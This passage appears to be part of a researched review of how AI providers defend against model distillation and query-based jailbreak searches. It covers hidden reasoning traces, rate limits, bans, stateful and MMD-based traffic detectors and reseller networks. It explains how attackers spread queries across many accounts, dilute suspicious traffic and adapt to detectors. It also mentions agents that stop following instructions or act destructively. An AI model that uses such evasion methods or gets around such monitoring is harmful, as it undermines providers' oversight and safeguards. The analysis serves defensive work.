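*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), published two months before OpenAI's report, found that after reinforcement learning, student models taught from what APIs normally show did about as well as those taught from full reasoning. The students were versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics using material from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Gemini, the researchers had no full reasoning to compare against.

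Their explanation is that distillation increases the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many tries, and that reinforcement learning then makes the successful approaches more reliable. The teaching material only has to help the student reach a solution occasionally, so an approximate version of the reasoning may be enough.

Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Javaheri and colleagues used small students and mathematics problems, while OpenAI found an advantage for full reasoning on security tasks when the student could write at great length. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. A test with a large student, long tasks and extensive reinforcement learning would show which difference matters. Until then, it is safer to assume that hiding reasoning slows a well-equipped distiller but does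 not stop it.

Earlier results may overstate the protection for the same reason. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning cut students' accuracy in mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect their ability to write code. However, Javaheri and colleagues say that every earlier study they knew of measured students straight after distillation, without further training.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a defense that leaves the reasoning visible but makes it worse teaching material by changing how the teacher model samples words. It reports that students learn significantly less from a teacher of the same accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defense at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. The students did worse at first but nearly caught up after reinforcement learning, so their early results were misleading. A provider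 probably couldn't sell a model that had lost even 10% of its performance.

Refusing all requests in a sensitive field may work better than degrading every answer. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Such a block gives a rival no answers to train on, but it also blocks requests from professionals who defend computer systems.

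### What honest users lose

Under OpenAI's new protections, the API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if anything earlier in that conversation changes, according to 日本時事新聞. Developers often make such changes in ordinary work, such as when they replace old messages with a summary or trim a tool's output. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without editing it, and offers a tool that shortens a conversation without losing the later reasoning.

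Anthropic announced similar defenses on October 12. It said the defenses had reduced the amount of reasoning extracted through its own platform by between 90% and more than 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November report doesn't include a figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

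O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning. He argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to check what an AI agent is doing. Reasoning isn't always a reliable account of a model's behavior, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and seeing it can let someone intervene before the agent does something destructive. The provider can still monitor the full text but may not know what the customer authorized the agent to do.

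## Do rate limits, account bans and traffic monitoring stop it?

A provider can also restrict who sends queries and how many, without changing the model's answers. Rate limits cap how fast an account can send requests. Bans close accounts that send too many flagged requests. Account-level monitoring checks many requests together for signs of an optimization search or bulk collection of outputs. How well each control works depends mainly on how many queries the attacker needs.

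| Control | Short attack (up to about 100 queries) | Long search (10,000 queries or more) | Bulk collection for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Almost no effect | Slow down a single account | Slow down a single account |
| Bans | Often come too late | Add a large cost, because the search keeps triggering filters | Add little until the provider recognizes the campaign |
| Account-level monitoring | Has too little data | Has a clear pattern to look for | Has a pattern to look for if the provider can link the accounts |

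### How low would a rate limit have to be?

The main APIs accept thousands of requests a minute from a paying customer, so their rate limits don't hinder most attacks. If a provider allowed each account only 100 requests a day, a 50-query jailbreak would still finish on the first day, but a 10,000-query search would take 100 days and a 660,000-query search 18 years. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish even the longest search in a week. Evolution strategies and similar methods are easy to split across accounts. A limit of 100 requests a day would also make the API useless to a company whose software serves thousands of people.

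Distillers have stayed far below current rate limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is at most about 860 per account per day on average, or less than one a minute, far below what Anthropic's standard accounts allow. The operators probably needed thousands of accounts because of bans, spending caps and the risk of detection, not because of rate limits.

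A provider can make rate limits more effective by tightening them only for suspicious accounts. 许超 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic now does this to accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Most honest customers never notice, but the provider first has to identify the suspicious accounts.

### What bans add

If a provider bans accounts for flagged requests, a long search that triggers a filter hundreds of thousands of times could use up thousands of accounts. But honest customers also trigger filters, and it is hard to choose a rule that spares them. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a business that sends a million requests a month collects about 1,000 flags. A rule that closed accounts after ten flags would close that business's account within about seven hours.

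The provider could judge each account by the share of its requests that are flagged instead of the number. Then a student with one wrongly flagged request out of 20 would look worse than the business, and an attacker could lower the share by adding harmless requests. Neither rule works well alone, so a provider also has to consider how serious each flagged request is.

Fast bans hinder distillation more than short jailbreaks. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许超. An account sending 860 exchanges a day would complete about 70 in two hours, too few to be much use for distillation, but a 50-query jailbreak can finish in a minute.

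OpenAI tries to ban whole networks of coordinated accounts at once. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the company bans thousands of these accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and that the rate rose sharply over the summer. If a network has 5,000 accounts that cost $5 each, a mistake that exposes all of them costs the attacker $25,000 instead of the $5 lost when one account is banned. Banning the whole network can also cut off unrelated customers who bought access through the same reseller.

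### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Bans usually rely on filters that check requests one at a time. Stateful detection instead keeps a record of past queries and checks whether a new one looks like part of an attacker's search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed the idea for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). An attacker who estimates a gradient has to test many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do.

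Their detector uses a neural network, E, to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For each new image x, it finds the k most similar images in its record and calculates the average distance to them:

D(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

If D(x) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that if the classifier's training images arrived in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them. Averaging over several neighbors also makes one accidental duplicate less likely to cause an alarm.

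*Blacklight* (2020) identified two weaknesses in the 2019 detector. The detector's network was so hard to train that it existed only for small datasets, and comparing images took so much computation that the detector cleared its record of past queries after each detection. It therefore caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight replaced the network with hashes, short fingerprints that a computer can look up quickly. It rounds pixel values before hashing, so nearly identical images tend to share fingerprints.

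*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that the detector Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers later made such detectors less effective by adapting to them.

Legitimate queries can also be similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical and could trigger either detector. It also describes boundary detection, which ignores similarity and looks for accounts that send many images whose top two class probabilities are nearly equal. This catches attackers working near a decision boundary, but they may be close to succeeding by then.

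Innocent queries that look alike are a much bigger problem for detection on text APIs. A company's chatbot puts the same system prompt before every message, and an AI agent may resend its whole conversation at each step. A detector that flagged near-copies would flag both. If it can ignore this repetition, it should work better against searches that change a suffix one token at a time. Methods such as PAIR are harder to catch because they rewrite the whole prompt.

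### Testing a whole window of traffic

Distillation requests needn't resemble one another closely, so a provider has to look for a subtler change in the overall mix. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed a test for this in June. It takes a window of 1,500 requests, from one account or many, and compares it with traffic the provider believes to be ordinary. A small language model turns each request into a list of numbers, and a function k scores how similar two requests are, from 0 to 1. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

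MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

x and x′ are ordinary requests, and y and y′ come from the window. If the window also contains ordinary requests, all three averages are about the same and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose instead that the window contains only attack requests, with an average similarity of 0.50 to each other. If ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.20 to each other and 0.15 to the attack requests, MMD² is 0.20 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.40.

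The signal weakens quickly when the attacker's requests are mixed with others. If the attacker's requests make up a share ρ of the window, MMD² falls to 0.40ρ², which is 0.004 at 10% and 0.001 at 5%. Halving the attacker's share cuts MMD² to a quarter, and random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so the provider needs a window about four times as large.

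Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack requests with ordinary ones. The attack requests came from four published methods of copying a model and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions and text from Wikipedia. The ordinary requests included chatbot conversations, news articles and film reviews. The table compares MMD with Mahalanobis distance, an older method that scores how unusual each request is on its own.

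| Attack requests in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older method was better at finding heavily diluted attacks, but it flagged about one in seven ordinary windows. Window size mattered as much as the theory suggests. On five of the pairings, MMD found 74.4% of attacks when they made up 5% of requests and windows held 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% when windows held 100. Detectors designed for images didn't transfer well. The original version of PRADA, a 2019 detector of model copying, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart.

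Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used requests that looked more like ordinary traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% in the one setting they tested. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, because the less suspicious requests made worse training data. At a share of 10% or more, the test still caught every window.

The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is probably lower than a real API would see. In each pairing, the ordinary test windows came from the same collection as the reference traffic, so they resembled it. A law firm's requests differ greatly from an API's average traffic, and a test run on that account alone could flag it every time. The provider could instead compare each account with its own earlier traffic, but a new customer has none, and an attacker's may consist entirely of attacks.

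The reference traffic also has to be free of attack traffic. When 1% of it came from the attacker, the detection rate for attacks making up 5% of monitored traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of it came from the attacker, the test flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows because they lacked the attack traffic present in the reference. A provider that has unknowingly served millions of distillation requests may therefore have trouble deciding what ordinary traffic looks like.

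### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. The detector finds 99 attackers but also flags about 1,000 honest accounts, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

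Anthropic has accused some distillers of using about 25,000 accounts. If that many of the million accounts belonged to attackers, the same detector's flags would be correct much more often.

| | 100 attacker accounts | 25,000 attacker accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 99 | 24,750 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | 975 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9% | 96% |

The base-rate problem mainly makes it hard to catch individuals who search for jailbreaks. It is less of an obstacle to catching a large distillation network, because the network has so many accounts to find.

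With 100 attackers, banning every flagged account would remove about ten honest customers for each attacker. Reviewing all 1,099 alerts by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 550 hours. If the provider repeated the test every day and the errors were random, it would get about 1,000 new false alerts each day. Adding a second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave 98 attackers and one honest customer flagged by both. Real tests are seldom independent, though, since both may flag a customer whose work is unusual but legitimate.

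In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. This reduces what a distiller gains without revealing that the provider has noticed. But in the example with 100 attackers, it would also give worse answers to 1,000 honest customers, who would have no way of knowing. Openly lowering the rate limit or asking for identification seems a better first step, because an honest customer can object or comply.

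### What Anthropic says has worked

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports the most favorable figure from a provider, the 90% to 99% cut in harvested data, but describes the evidence as early. Anthropic based this estimate on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which was 10 to 100 times lower after the changes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

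许超 describes three layers of defense. The first limits how customers can reuse Claude's hidden reasoning. API accounts created after August 31, 2026, can't edit the earlier conversation when using Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced in response.

The second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third makes repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened usage limits and, since September 24, has charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards. The charge is small compared with the cost of losing accounts. At the earlier estimates of 1.2 cents per query and 50 cents per flag, it adds about 2% to the cost of each flag.

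Because Anthropic introduced these measures together with bans, the overall figure doesn't show which of them mattered most. It also counts only extraction that Anthropic recognizes, so it would fall if some distillers kept collecting through a method or reseller the company hasn't identified. Others may have moved to another company's model, which would help Anthropic but not the industry.

A 90% cut could also leave many exchanges. If the same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, 1.5 million to 15 million would remain. The upper figure is close to the total for all three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Distillers can still train on summaries of a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and one trained on summarized reasoning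 scored 71.8%.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which is evidence that it takes distillation seriously. But distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run, and that is a reason to expect weaker enforcement elsewhere.

### Identity checks and trusted users

Monitoring is easier if the provider knows who its customers are. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it called the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy usage relative to the price of a subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

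Verification doesn't help much when the attacker uses someone else's identity. Proxy services open accounts with false names and stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, which let them benefit from the owner's good record. Anthropic described one case in which criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

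Tiered access goes further by reserving the most dangerous capabilities for approved users. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a toxic agent and a classifier can't reliably detect which one the user intends. An approved group is also much easier to monitor. If it has 1,000 members, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces an average of one false alert each time all the members are checked, which a person can investigate properly.

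Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is encouraging, but distillers may have preferred models that were easier to reach. Requiring approval also excludes people who have legitimate work but no recognized institution, and a person's institution doesn't always show what they intend to do. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

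Account-level monitoring requires the provider to keep some record of what customers do. Some businesses have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests, often because the material is confidential. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked users get around its controls, and considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biology capabilities safely. Retaining data to catch attackers therefore reduces confidentiality for customers with sensitive data.

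### Resellers and networks of accounts

The main limit on all these controls is that an attacker can pose as many customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies use the same proxy services. According to the US agencies' advisory, distillers switch automatically between a developer's own API, cloud platforms and resellers when one route is blocked.

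Testing accounts one at a time is very slow when requests are spread across many of them. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, so one account would take about nine months to fill a 1,500-request window. The provider has to link the accounts first and then test them together. Anthropic, for example, linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

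In the Moonshot case, according to Anthropic, the requests were real questions relayed from Moonshot's own customers, who thought a Kimi model was answering them. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. This is harder to detect because a test like MMD relies on attack requests differing from ordinary ones, and these requests were ordinary. The provider could still notice the relay from its network traffic or accounts, but perhaps not from the questions.

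Some distillers buy saved conversations from proxy operators instead of sending requests themselves. The operators often record these conversations without their users' knowledge. Rate limits and bans can't affect the buyer, who may not have an account, and the operator may already have sold the conversations by the time the provider closes the operator's accounts.

Companies share information with each other to reduce these gaps. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. If a network divides its traffic equally among three companies' platforms, each company sees only a third of it, and linking the accounts may require data from all three. But the companies are competitors, and the most useful records often contain customers' private information.

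### Are these controls decisive?

The argument for relying on rate limits, bans and monitoring is strongest for long searches against well-defended models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study of one-bit searches, calls for monitoring across batches of requests because its search raised very many flags, each of which is a chance for the provider to intervene. The search ran on accounts exempt from bans.

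Short attacks give monitoring few chances to detect them. Some jailbreak searches finish within 25 queries, and a suffix optimized on a surrogate model needs only one query per attempt. *AdvQDet* (2024) treats transfer attacks as separate from the query-based attacks that stateful detection is meant to catch. If the result of a long search works on new questions, one person can run the search and publish the result, and later users need only send the finished text. Monitoring can still help at that stage, because the same unusual text arriving from many accounts is easy to recognize, but the first users will probably get their answers.

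The number of queries an attacker needs, whether 25 or 600,000, depends largely on the model's training and filters. If these defenses are weak, the attack succeeds before the account has enough history to examine. Stronger defenses force a longer search, which bans and monitoring can then make much more expensive. Account controls therefore can't make up for weak training and filters, but they can add a lot of protection when those defenses are already good.

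Distillation always takes many queries, so monitoring has a better chance of catching it even when every answer is harmless. Resellers are the larger problem for distillation. For jailbreaks, the most useful missing evidence is how far a competent attacker gets on ordinary accounts with bans in force. Using accounts exempt from bans let AISI show that the search could work, but kept it from measuring how much harder bans would have made the attack.
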